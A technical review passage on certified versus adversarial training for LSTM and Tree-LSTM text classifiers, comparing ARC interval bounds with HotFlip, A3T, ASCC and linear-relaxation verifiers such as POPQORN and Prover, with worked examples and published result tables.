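| the movie | 1 | 1 | film; movies | copy from the leaf |
| to the movie | 0 | 0 | to the movie | merge |
| to the movie | 0 | 1 | to the film; to the movies | merge |
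| to the movie | 1 | 0 | to movie; the movie | join of a merge and a copy |
| to the movie | 1 | 1 | to film; to movies; the film; the movies | join of a merge and a copy |

In the last row, the attacker can make the deletion in either part of the sentence. If the attacker deletes "the", ARC merges "to" with the box for "film" and "movies". If the attacker deletes "to", ARC carries up the box for "the film" and "the movies" from the node below without further calculation. ARC joins these two boxes and then joins all four boxes at the root before computing the scores.

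The four boxes at the root cover the same nine strings as in the sequence example. The calculation takes ten interval steps (four at the leaves and six merges), compared with seven for the sequence.

### The cost of dividing the edits

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps for a tree grows in proportion to its size times the square of the product of the edit limits. For a sequence, the product isn't squared. The square comes from the merging rule, which must pair the lists of counts on the left with those on the right.

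Up to $\delta$ edits of one kind can be split between two phrases in $(\delta+1)(\delta+2)/2$ ways. With a limit of two synonyms and two duplications, each parent needs at most 6 × 6 = 36 merges, and each leaf needs three steps. A sentence has one fewer parent than it has words, so the total is below 39 interval steps per word, compared with at most 27 for a sequence. If both limits rise to five, the figures are 444 for a tree and 126 for a sequence.

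A parent reaches these maximums only if both its children are long enough to contain all the edits. Because a single word can take only one edit, a parent with a single-word child requires at most 21 merges with edit limits of two and 96 with limits of five. Certifying a tree that adds one word at a time therefore takes about as much computation as certifying a sequence.

### The path from a word to the root

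In a twenty-word sentence, the first word's influence passes through twenty LSTM steps before it reaches the final state. Most paths in a parse tree are shorter. *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017) reports an average distance of 5.7 from the root to a word in trees from the Stanford Parser. *Quantifying the vanishing gradient and long distance dependency problem* (Le and Zuidema, 2016) reports that more than three quarters of the leaves in SST are at a depth of less than ten.

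The intervals should loosen less over shorter paths. In the earlier example of a weight matrix that rotates two hidden coordinates, the box grew by a factor of 1.4 at every step. If nothing else limits it, the box is about 7.5 times as wide after six steps and over 800 times as wide after twenty. Also, in a tree, any phrase without edits enters the merge as a single point and adds no width of its own.

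But a short path also passes through fewer forget gates, so the network forgets less. Suppose every word can change, each adds the same width to the memory, and every forget gate is 0.9. After 32 words, a sequence accumulates about 9.7 times the width of one word, while a balanced tree, in which each word passes through five merges, accumulates 18.9 times. ARC's edit limits should prevent most of this accumulation, since only a few words can change at once.

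These calculations only cover simplified cells, and no published experiment directly compares interval growth in trees and sequences. Le and Zuidema tested a related question, whether information from deep in a tree reaches the root. They generated random trees over 21 to 30 numbers, in which a single keyword determined the label. A Tree-LSTM stayed above 90% accuracy until the keyword was about eight levels down, then did increasingly worse. A plain recursive network without gates began to fail when the keyword was more than three levels down. Gates that let a keyword through would also let through the interval around it, so a network can't keep its intervals narrow just by blocking long paths.

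The available certificates don't show an advantage for trees. Certified accuracy was 11 to 21 points below robust accuracy for ARC's Tree-LSTMs. For its LSTMs, the published gaps were 4.5 to 8.6 points, or 4.5 to 5.3 after Zhang's later correction to one figure. However, this comparison is a poor test of the effect of path length, because the Tree-LSTMs chose among five labels instead of two.

### A much smaller weight on the bound

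Zhang and colleagues also gave the loss bound less weight when training Tree-LSTMs. They chose its final weight κ from values between 0.05 and 0.10, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 for LSTMs and bidirectional LSTMs. The ordinary loss counts nine times as much as the bound when κ is 0.10, and equally when κ is 0.5. The Tree-LSTMs reached their final settings over 20 epochs and then trained for ten more.

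The paper gives no reason for the small weights, but the bounds may have been so loose that a larger weight would have stopped the network from learning the task. A network that gives all five labels the same score has an ordinary loss and a loss bound of $\log 5$, or 1.61, so its objective is 1.61 for any κ. Suppose another network has learned something useful and has an ordinary loss of 1.2, but its loss bound is 4. With κ at 0.1, its objective is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.48, which is better than 1.61. With κ at 0.5, its objective is 2.6, so training would favour the network that scores all labels equally.

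A small weight avoids this problem, but training then narrows the network's intervals less. This may explain part of the gap between robust and certified accuracy, regardless of any effect from the tree's shape.

### When an edit changes the parse

ARC assumes that the tree stays the same apart from the edit. A classifier that receives plain text would have to run a parser on the edited sentence, and the parser might return a different tree. When "pretty" is duplicated in "pretty dicey", ARC's rule groups the two copies together and then adds "dicey". A parser might instead group the second "pretty" with "dicey" and then add the first. The Tree-LSTM would then compute different states, and the certificate doesn't cover the parser's tree.

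Synonyms can cause the same problem. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (2022) describes a test that replaces words using WordNet, a database of word meanings. The test generates several altered versions of each sentence and searches for one whose parse stays close to the original, which would be unnecessary if replacing a word never affected the parse.

Covering every possible parse would be a much larger task, because a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary trees. A certifier would also have to analyse the parser to rule most of them out.

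Another option is to avoid the parser. *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) replaced parse trees with balanced trees, which repeatedly split the words in half without regard to grammar. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points on each of seven classification tasks. Swapping a synonym can't alter a balanced tree, because its shape depends only on the number of words. But deleting or duplicating a word moves the split points, so ARC's local edits wouldn't produce the right tree. Nobody seems to have tried certified training with balanced trees.

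No one appears to have published a new method for certifying Tree-LSTMs on text since ARC. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes several certificates for recurrent networks, but only ARC has rules for trees. Zhang repeated those rules in his 2024 thesis without changing them or the amount of computation they require.

Researchers have certified graph neural networks, which process items joined by links, against changes to the links. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers changes to the training data, a different threat from a new parse at test time, but its baseline would be useful for trees too. The baseline is a network that ignores the links, so no change to them can affect it, and the paper treats any lower certified accuracy as trivial. For a Tree-LSTM certified against changes of parse, the corresponding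 baseline would be an ordinary LSTM, which doesn't use a parse.

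## How does certified training differ from adversarial training, and which gives more robust models?

Most defences for text use adversarial training, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*. Let $z_{\text{found}}$ be the most damaging version of a text that its search finds. The loss on that version, the true worst-case loss and the interval bound always come in the same order:

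$$L_\theta(z_{\text{found}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in S(x)} L_\theta(z, y) \;\le\; \overline{L}_\theta(x, y).$$

Only a small upper bound, as used in certified training, guarantees a small worst-case loss. But that bound may not be the loss on any real text, while adversarial training always uses the loss on a real one. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that either approximation can be severely wrong, so experiments are needed to find out which method gives the more robust network.

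### One review, three training steps

Take the positive review "a moving film", in which an attacker may replace "moving" with "touching" and "film" with "movie". Let $x$ be 1 if the attacker replaces "moving" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ record the same for "film". Suppose a made-up network gives the review the score

$$s = b + p\,(x + y) - q\,xy, \qquad b = 1,\; p = 0.3,\; q = 2,$$

and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The original scores 1, either swap alone raises the score to 1.3, and both together lower it to −0.4. The network is therefore wrong only on "a touching movie".

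A greedy search tries each swap alone, finds that both raise the score, and returns the original review, whose loss is 0.31. A search that tries all four versions finds the true worst-case loss, 0.91. The interval rules put $p(x+y)$ in [0, 0.6] and $qxy$ in [0, 2], so the lower bound on the score is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, and the loss bound is 1.31. No version scores −1, because $xy$ is 1 only when $x + y$ is 2.

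Each method then adjusts the parameters to raise the score it has computed:

- After the failed search, that score is $b$, so only $b$ changes.
- After the successful search, it is $b + 2p - q$, so training raises $b$ and $p$ and lowers $q$.
- With intervals, it is $b - q$, so training raises $b$ and lowers $q$ but leaves $p$ alone.

The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 0.5, with all the weight on the loss in question.

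| Training step | Loss before the step | New $b$, $p$, $q$ | Lowest real score | Interval lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00, 0.30, 2.00 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Failed search | 0.31 | 1.13, 0.30, 2.00 | −0.27 | −0.87 |
| Successful search | 0.91 | 1.30, 0.90, 1.70 | 1.30 | −0.40 |
| Interval bound | 1.31 | 1.37, 0.30, 1.63 | 0.33 | −0.27 |

After the failed search, the network still misclassifies "a touching movie". After the successful search, it classifies every version correctly, with the widest margin, but this cannot be proved with intervals because the lower end of $p(x+y)$ is 0 however large $p$ becomes. The interval step gives a smaller real margin but comes closest to a proof. A second interval step would raise the lower bound to 0.30 and complete the certificate, while a second successful search would leave the bound at −0.29.

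### HotFlip: following the gradient to a damaging edit

For longer texts, a search needs some way to decide which versions to try. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a word-level network, the estimated effect of replacing the word $w$ at position $t$ with $w'$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (\phi(w') - \phi(w)) \cdot \nabla_{x_t} L,$$

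where $\nabla_{x_t} L$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. One forward and one backward pass through the network supply the gradients for all positions, so the attack can rank every possible swap without running the network on each one.

HotFlip combines several edits with a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most promising partly edited texts and recomputes the gradient after each edit. With a beam of ten and a limit of $r$ edits, this takes on the order of $10r$ forward and backward passes. Testing every single-character change exactly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. HotFlip can also insert or delete a character, which it treats as a series of replacements because the later characters in the word shift.

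The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly. In the example above, the gradient at the original review predicts that each swap raises the score by 0.3 and that making both raises it to 1.6, but making both actually lowers it to −0.4. An attack that ranks versions by this estimate would put the most damaging one last.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the HotFlip attack on a news classifier that uses a convolution to combine characters and passes the result to a two-layer LSTM. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters and succeeded on 98.2% of the test articles. After adversarial training, it succeeded on 69.3%. Adversarial training also reduced the error on unaltered articles from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas certified training usually increases it.

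An attack success rate of 69.3% is still high. Beam search was too slow to repeat throughout training, so the researchers instead flipped 20% of the characters at once after a single backward pass. They attribute most of the remaining failures to training against a weaker attack than the one used at test time, which is a risk whenever training relies on a faster, weaker search.

### The same networks trained four ways

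Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with HotFlip training and data augmentation on three kinds of recurrent network. Each perturbation set allows two kinds of edit, with up to two edits of each kind. In their HotFlip test, a network must correctly classify the original text and the five most damaging versions the attack finds.

The results below are percentages. "Robust" is the accuracy measured by enumeration. The first table is for an ordinary LSTM on SST2.

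| Edits | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, synonyms | Standard | 84.6 | 71.9 | 4.6 | 68.9 |
| | Augmentation | 84.0 | 77.0 | 5.5 | 74.4 |
| | HotFlip | 84.0 | 78.7 | 4.3 | 74.6 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.8 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Duplications, synonyms | Standard | 84.6 | 64.0 | 0.5 | 55.1 |
| | Augmentation | 84.7 | 70.2 | 0.3 | 61.5 |
| | HotFlip | 82.5 | 75.9 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
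| | ARC | 80.2 | 70.0 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Deletions, duplications | Standard | 84.6 | 73.7 | 1.2 | 65.2 |
| | Augmentation | 84.5 | 75.4 | 0.4 | 68.3 |
| | HotFlip | 84.4 | 80.6 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 78.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The HotFlip-trained LSTMs are robust on 62.0% to 74.6% of sentences, but ARC can certify at most 4.3%. As in the worked example, adversarial training can make a network robust in a way that cannot be proved with interval bounds.

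HotFlip training gives higher accuracy than ARC against the HotFlip attack in all three cases, but ARC has higher robust accuracy in each, so someone who tested only with HotFlip would choose the less robust network. With duplications and synonyms, HotFlip training leads by 5.9 points on the attack and trails by 2.0 points on the full set.

For these LSTMs, the advantage of HotFlip training over augmentation was mostly limited to the HotFlip attack. Training on HotFlip's gradient-guided edits instead of random ones raised accuracy under that attack by 1.7 to 5.7 points, but robust accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

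The SST2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so each figure has a sampling error of about one point. ARC's leads of 2.4 and 2.0 points are modest relative to that error, but its lead of 5.9 points for deletions and duplications is much harder to attribute to chance.

The contrast is sharper for bidirectional LSTMs on the same sentences.

| Edits | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
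| Deletions, synonyms | Standard | 83.0 | 71.1 | 8.2 | 68.0 |
| | Augmentation | 83.2 | 75.1 | 8.7 | 72.9 |
| | HotFlip | 83.6 | 79.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| | ARC | 83.5 | 78.7 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Duplications, synonyms | Standard | 83.0 | 63.4 | 2.1 | 56.1 |
| | Augmentation | 83.5 | 66.8 | 1.3 | 59.1 |
| | HotFlip | 82.8 | 76.6 | 0.1 | 55.5 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 71.4 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| Deletions, duplications | Standard | 83.0 | 72.5 | 6.4 | 65.5 |
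| | Augmentation | 84.6 | 75.0 | 4.6 | 68.6 |
| | HotFlip | 83.5 | 79.1 | 0.0 | 55.7 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 76.2 | 66.2 | 71.8 |

With deletions and duplications, HotFlip training raised accuracy under its own attack from 72.5% to 79.1% but lowered robust accuracy from 65.5% to 55.7%. Training may have changed the gradients so that they no longer point towards the damaging edits, as in the made-up network where each swap looks harmless, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a network trained against an attack needs to be tested with something other than that attack.

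Tree-LSTMs choose among the five labels of SST, so all their accuracies are lower.

| Edits | Training | Clean | HotFlip | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions, synonyms | Standard | 50.3 | 39.9 | 4.1 | 33.8 |
| | Augmentation | 47.5 | 40.8 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| | HotFlip | 49.5 | 43.4 | 1.6 | 38.4 |
| | ARC | 46.4 | 43.4 | 30.9 | 41.9 |
| Duplications, synonyms | Standard | 50.3 | 33.4 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
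| | Augmentation | 48.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| | HotFlip | 48.7 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| | ARC | 46.1 | 39.0 | 17.1 | 37.6 |
| Deletions, duplications | Standard | 50.3 | 40.1 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| | Augmentation | 47.6 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 29.0 |
| | HotFlip | 49.5 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| | ARC | 46.5 | 43.8 | 19.2 | 40.0 |

ARC certifies only 17.1% to 30.9% of these sentences but again has the highest robust accuracy in every case, by 3.5 to 8.6 points. With duplications and synonyms, the Tree-LSTM stays correct under every edit on about a third of the sentences it classifies correctly after standard training, 60% after HotFlip training, and 82% after ARC training. Training on the bound can thus make a network much more robust even when the bound is too loose to certify most sentences and has a weight of at most 0.10 in the objective.

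The researchers who invented ARC ran these comparisons. They tuned the weight on ARC's bound but describe no similar tuning for the baselines. HotFlip is also an early attack, so the tables do not show how ARC compares with adversarial training that uses a better search.

### Searching over some edits and bounding the rest

A3T (Augmented Abstract Adversarial Training), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 for convolutional networks, divides the permitted edits into two groups. It searches over the first group and keeps the two most damaging versions it finds. Around each, it computes an interval bound that covers the edits in the second group, and it trains on the larger of the two bounds:

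$$\max_{z \in \text{found}(x)} \overline{L}_\theta(z, y).$$

A3T's estimate of the worst-case loss can be too low, for example if the search misses a damaging deletion, or too high if the intervals are loose. Because the estimate can be too low, A3T gives no certificate.

The researchers divided the edits by hand into two groups. They used intervals for synonyms and for letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard, and a search for deletions, insertions, duplications and swaps of adjacent letters. The search used either HotFlip or full enumeration. The table gives the clean accuracy of a convolutional network on SST2, then its robust accuracy under up to two edits of each kind.

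| Training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.4 / 64.4 | 82.4 / 47.9 | 82.4 / 42.4 |
| HotFlip | 80.8 / 68.3 | 80.8 / 56.0 | 81.2 / 51.0 |
| A3T with HotFlip | 80.2 / 70.2 | 79.9 / 57.7 | 78.8 / 55.1 |
| A3T with enumeration | 79.9 / 71.2 | 79.0 / 62.7 | 77.7 / 59.8 |

Putting intervals around the HotFlip results raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Replacing HotFlip with enumeration raised it by another 1.0 to 5.0 points, so a better search helped about as much as the intervals did. On a character-level SST2 network, however, A3T with HotFlip reached 32.9% robust accuracy against one deletion and one neighbouring-key typo, compared with 38.0% for HotFlip training alone.

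In the same paper, training on intervals alone lowered the character network's clean accuracy on SST2 to 58.8%, with one swap of adjacent letters and one neighbouring-key typo. A3T kept it at 73.6% with HotFlip and 70.2% with enumeration. The effect on robust accuracy is less clear. According to the text, the 47.0% from intervals alone is much lower than both A3T results, but the table lists those as 35.2% and 48.7%. On news articles, intervals alone matched the best A3T network, with a robust accuracy of 86.9% against 86.8%.

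ARC allows the same division for LSTMs, because it can bound any subset of the edits while a search handles the others. Zhang and colleagues tried this, enumerating the edits they did not bound. Each cell gives clean, certified and robust accuracy on SST2, and the first column lists the edits covered by intervals during training.

| Edits bounded in training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms |
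|---|---|---|
| Deletions or duplications only | 83.2 / 15.1 / 68.6 | 82.6 / 15.9 / 66.7 |
| Synonyms only | 81.4 / 71.1 / 75.8 | 83.0 / 48.8 / 65.4 |
| Both (ordinary ARC) | 82.5 / 72.5 / 77.0 | 80.2 / 55.4 / 64.0 |

For duplications and synonyms, both mixed methods had higher clean and robust accuracy than ordinary ARC. Bounding only the duplications gave the LSTM with the highest robust accuracy, 66.7%, but ARC could certify just 15.9% of the sentences, so a designer who wants the most proofs would choose a different network. For deletions and synonyms, ordinary ARC had the best robust accuracy and the most certificates.

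### ASCC: searching between the synonyms

HotFlip jumps from one word to another, guided by an estimate that may be poor over such a distance. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, let the search move continuously between words instead. Their method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), replaces each embedding with a weighted average of the embeddings of the permitted words $a_1, a_2, \dots$ at that position:

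$$\hat{x}_t = \sum_j w_{tj}\,\phi(a_j), \qquad w_{tj} = \frac{e^{v_{tj}}}{\sum_k e^{v_{tk}}}.$$

These are softmax weights, so the result lies in the convex hull of the permitted words' embeddings. For "movie" and "film", the hull is the line segment between the two embeddings, which is much smaller than their box. The search takes ten gradient steps to make the network's prediction worse, and it can adjust the numbers $v_{tj}$ freely.

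An average of several words is usually not the embedding of any word. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective, proportional to the average over positions of

$$\mathcal{H}(w_t) = -\sum_j w_{tj} \log w_{tj}.$$

The entropy of the weights is zero when one word has all the weight and largest when the weight is spread evenly, so penalizing it pushes each weighted average towards a real substitution. The network then trains on its ordinary loss plus a term that measures how far the prediction moves between the original and altered embeddings. For a convolutional network on IMDB, adding the entropy penalty raised accuracy under one attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

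The hull contains every permitted word, so the largest loss over the hull is at least the worst-case loss. But ten gradient steps may not reach that maximum, so the loss that ASCC finds may be above or below the true worst case and does not certify robustness.

Dong and colleagues compared ASCC with the interval training of Jia and colleagues on IMDB, using bidirectional LSTMs and the same lists of substitutes. They tested the models against the genetic attack and PWWS, which estimates how much each word matters to the prediction and then replaces words greedily.

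| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise added to embeddings | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| HotFlip, with words | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| Intervals | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| ASCC | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Both HotFlip and ASCC beat interval training here, on unaltered reviews as well as under attack. The 59.6% for interval training is lower than that network's certified accuracy of 63.0%, but this doesn't contradict the proof, because PWWS could use substitutes that the certified set excluded as implausible based on a language model's scores.

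Accuracy under attack can overstate the robustness of a network trained against a search, as it did for the bidirectional LSTMs on SST2. ASCC did well against two attacks that work differently from its own search, which makes such an overestimate less likely, but the network's robust accuracy could still be well below 77.1%. The certificate guarantees that the interval-trained network has a robust accuracy of at least 63.0% on its own perturbation set.

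Much of ASCC's benefit comes from the word embeddings, which it changes during training. Dong and colleagues froze the resulting embeddings and trained a new LSTM on them with ordinary training. It reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. They also gave all interchangeable words the same embedding, an approach Jia and colleagues had rejected because it merges "good" with "bad". The resulting classifier was right on 71.3% of the reviews, whatever swaps an attacker made. This crude guarantee covers more reviews than the interval-trained LSTM's certificates.

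Jia and colleagues left out adversarial training as too slow, but ASCC took about two hours to train an LSTM on IMDB with one graphics card. Yang and colleagues measured 48 minutes per epoch for an interval LSTM, so 20 epochs would take 16 hours. The hardware may explain part of the difference, but adversarial training with a gradient search no longer looks like the slower choice.

### Where the search wins by enumeration

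Zhang and colleagues also trained ASCC themselves and measured its robust accuracy on IMDB by enumerating the variants of each review with one or two synonym swaps. The networks are bidirectional LSTMs, and the figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Certified, 1 swap | Robust, 1 swap | Clean | Certified, 2 swaps | Robust, 2 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, any number of swaps | 76.8 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 64.8 | 68.3 |
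| ASCC, any number of swaps | 82.8 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 82.8 | 0.0 | 80.8 |
| ARC, for the given limit | 87.7 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 86.3 | 71.0 | 78.2 |

ARC is 1.1 points ahead of ASCC with one swap, and ASCC is 2.6 points ahead with two. These figures come from checking every permitted version of each review, so a weak attack can't explain them. ARC can't certify any reviews for the ASCC network, although that network classifies every permitted version correctly for four in five reviews.

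ASCC's advantage would probably grow with the number of swaps. Allowing a second swap lowered its network's robust accuracy by 0.7 points and ARC's by 4.4 points, even though ARC used a separate network trained for each limit. ASCC trains against changes to every word at once, so a limit of two swaps tests only a small part of what its network has learned to withstand. This prediction remains a guess because an IMDB review has too many possible versions to enumerate at much higher limits.

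Zhang and colleagues also kept the word embeddings fixed when they trained ASCC. Its inventors update the embeddings during training and credit them with much of the method's robustness, so the full method might do even better. The result counts against a general claim that training on an upper bound gives more robust recurrent networks. The evidence for that claim comes from comparisons with HotFlip and random edits, on short sentences and mostly with insertions or deletions. For synonym swaps in long reviews, adversarial training with a good search did at least as well as training on an upper bound.

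However, ASCC does not extend directly to insertions and deletions, because it averages the words that can appear at a fixed position. This may be why ARC's lead over the available searches tends to be larger for edits that change a text's length.

### Is the robustness worth the lost accuracy?

In the SST2 experiments, ARC lowered the clean accuracy of ordinary LSTMs by 2.0 to 4.4 points, while HotFlip training lowered it by 0.2 to 2.1. For Tree-LSTMs, ARC lowered it by about 4 points and HotFlip training by about 1. But under the edits written specially for film reviews, an LSTM trained with ARC had higher clean accuracy (82.3% against 79.6%) and higher robust accuracy (77.1% against 72.9%) than one trained with HotFlip.

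Whether a loss is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. Suppose a share $f$ of the texts comes from an attacker who always finds a damaging version if one exists, and the rest are unaltered. The classifier's overall accuracy is then

$$(1-f) \times \text{clean accuracy} + f \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

For ordinary LSTMs on SST2, ARC beats HotFlip training on this measure once $f$ exceeds 23% for deletions and duplications, 38% for deletions and synonyms, and 53% for duplications and synonyms. For bidirectional LSTMs, where HotFlip training did badly, the thresholds are only 2% to 19%. If the attacker uses HotFlip instead of a perfect search, the HotFlip-trained LSTMs are better for all three pairs at every value of $f$.

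The same calculation favours ARC on IMDB. With two swaps, ASCC is more robust, but ARC's clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher, so ASCC is better overall only if more than 57% of the reviews come from a perfect attacker. ARC has that advantage because it allows so few swaps. Interval training against any number of swaps gives lower clean accuracy and less robustness than ASCC.

These averages don't reflect the value of a certificate for an individual text. ARC can identify the 71.0% of test reviews that it proves withstand every pair of swaps. With ASCC, checking a review requires testing every combination of swaps, which becomes impossible as the limit on swaps rises. Someone who must justify a particular decision may therefore accept a slightly less robust network.

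### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still compares certified and adversarial training, mainly by testing both against attacks. *S-GBT* (2026) tests interval training, ASCC and three other existing defences against the genetic attack, PWWS and a third attack, on IMDB and a topic dataset with ten classes. It measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, so losing clean accuracy does not lower a defence's score. Applied to the IMDB figures above, this measure would widen ASCC's lead over ARC with two swaps from 2.6 points to 7.0.

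*AdaptDel* (2025) compares certificates based on random deletions with FreeLB, an adversarial training method, using attacks that include insertions, deletions and substitutions. The certified method resisted these attacks about as well as existing defences, and its main benefit was the larger range of edits it could certify.

This work still includes recurrent networks, since the method of Bouri and Saoud, one of the defences in the *S-GBT* comparison, covers LSTMs. But no comparison from these two years appears to repeat the most informative part of the ARC experiments, which measured the robust accuracy of recurrent networks by enumeration under insertions and deletions. Repeating that experiment with a stronger search than HotFlip would show how much of ARC's lead comes from the upper bound and how much from HotFlip's weakness.

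## Why train with intervals when tighter bounds exist?

ARC's intervals could not certify any IMDB reviews for the LSTM trained with ASCC, although that network withstood every pair of synonym swaps on about four in five reviews. Tighter bounds might prove some of that robustness. Since 2019, researchers have developed several tighter methods for recurrent networks, most based on linear relaxation. Unlike an interval, a linear bound can represent how one quantity falls as another rises.

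### Planes around a gate and a memory

In the earlier one-word cell, intervals gave the hidden state an upper bound of 0.253, although its true value never exceeds 0.039. The cell's embedding $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and its output gate $\sigma(-4x)$ decreases as the memory $c$ increases.

Let $a = -4x$ be the sum inside the gate. The hidden state is then $h = \sigma(a)\tanh(c)$, which forms a curved surface over the rectangle of possible values of $a$ and $c$. Any flat plane that lies above the whole surface gives an upper bound on $h$. For this cell, one such plane and a similar bound on the memory are

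$$h \le 0.03\,a + 0.221\,c + 0.13, \qquad c \le 0.557\,x + 0.041.$$

Substituting the second bound and $a = -4x$ into the first gives

$$h \le -0.12\,x + 0.123\,x + 0.139 = 0.003\,x + 0.139,$$

which is at most about 0.142. The two terms in $x$ almost cancel because the plane takes account of the closing gate. Working backwards in this way from the output to the embeddings is called *backsubstitution*.

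Good planes are hard to find. The best lines around a ReLU have a simple formula, but no formula gives the best planes around the surface $\sigma(a)\tanh(c)$, which is neither convex nor concave. POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) searches for planes by gradient descent, separately for each such operation at each time step. Cert-RNN (Du et al., 2021) uses *zonotopes*, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1, so terms in the same variable can cancel when the network adds two quantities. For the products, it chooses planes by working through cases.

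Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced POPQORN's search with linear programming, a fast standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Their verifier, Prover, samples 100 points $(p_i, q_i)$ from the rectangle and finds the lower plane with the smallest total gap to the surface at those points:

$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_i \left[\sigma(p_i)\tanh(q_i) - (A p_i + B q_i + C)\right],$$

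subject to the plane lying on or below the surface at every sample. The plane may still cut through the surface between samples, so Prover computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. It can do this exactly, because the largest violation must occur at a corner of the rectangle or at a root of one of a few simple equations.

A plane farther from the surface is sometimes more useful for the proof than the closest one, so Prover computes four more planes by sampling from the triangles formed by the rectangle's diagonals. It then takes a weighted average of all five and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the correct class's margin over a rival. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so the result stays sound as the weights change. In a small example from Ryou and colleagues, the margin's lower bound is −0.11 with single planes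 and 0.01 with averaged ones, which completes the proof.

### How far these verifiers reach

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on MNIST digits cut into seven pieces, which an LSTM with 32 hidden units processed one at a time. For changes to the first piece, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with averaged planes, and certified larger changes in both cases.

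Longer sequences were harder to certify. When every pixel could change by up to 0.01, Prover with averaged planes certified 91% of the images it tested for an LSTM that read each image in four pieces, but 63% for one that read seven. It also handled spoken digits, which averaged 14.7 time steps, and motion-sensor readings, for which the LSTM had four layers of 256 units. Ryou and colleagues did not test it on text.

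Their speech experiment directly measures how much intervals can reduce the share of inputs certified. A recording passes through a fixed calculation, which includes squares and logarithms, before it reaches the network. With noise at about a ten-thousandth of the recording's amplitude, Prover with single planes certified 70% of the spoken digits. When the researchers used intervals for the squares and logarithms and kept the planes everywhere else, the figure fell to 20%.

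Lin and colleagues tested their verifier, DeepPrism, on film reviews. DeepPrism chooses its upper and lower planes together so that the solid between them has a small volume and surface area, whereas Prover finds them separately. The table gives the percentage of reviews certified with single planes when each input number may change by up to the amount in the first column.

| Largest change | Prover | DeepPrism |
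|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77 | 84 |
| 0.07 | 48 | 59 |
| 0.09 | 27 | 28 |
| 0.11 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.13 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 2 |

Both verifiers took between 22 and 27 seconds, presumably per review. Lin and colleagues also report results for RNN-Guard, a 2023 method that uses a refined form of zonotope. However, its first five accuracies on film reviews are identical to its five on spoken digits, so one set is probably a copying error.

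DeepPrism's lead over Prover nearly disappeared when both used averaged planes. Dividing the rectangle more finely made a bigger difference. On MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.02, DeepPrism certified 20% of the images when it divided the rectangle into four triangles and 64% when it used sixteen smaller rectangles, while the time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

Lin and Hong instead tighten the bounds with the case splits described earlier. Because every split affects all later time steps, they select which units to split. They score each unit by its influence on the correct class, keep the five highest-scoring units whose ranges include both signs, and split the earliest ones first. For the gates of an LSTM, they place the split to minimize the area between the bounding lines.

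They tested splitting on small LSTMs with 50 MNIST images, enlarging the permitted change in steps of 0.001 until the proof failed without splitting. With splitting, the proof then succeeded for 19 to 38 images when the LSTM read each image in two pieces, but for only 8 to 15 when it read seven. Each success may be a small gain because the steps were so small. They also tested simpler recurrent networks on sequences of 30 to 45 pen strokes, and in some configurations splitting produced no additional proofs.

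POPQORN, Prover, DeepPrism and Lin and Hong's program only verify trained networks. Cert-RNN and RNN-Guard also try training with their bounds.

### ARC against POPQORN

Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN on synonym swaps, for one LSTM trained with ARC and one trained in the ordinary way.

| Network | Certified by ARC | Certified by POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5% | 28% |
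| ARC training | 67% | 22% |

On the ordinary network, the tighter method proved over five times as many examples as the intervals did. On the ARC-trained network, it proved only a third as many as the intervals did, even though it is supposed to be tighter.

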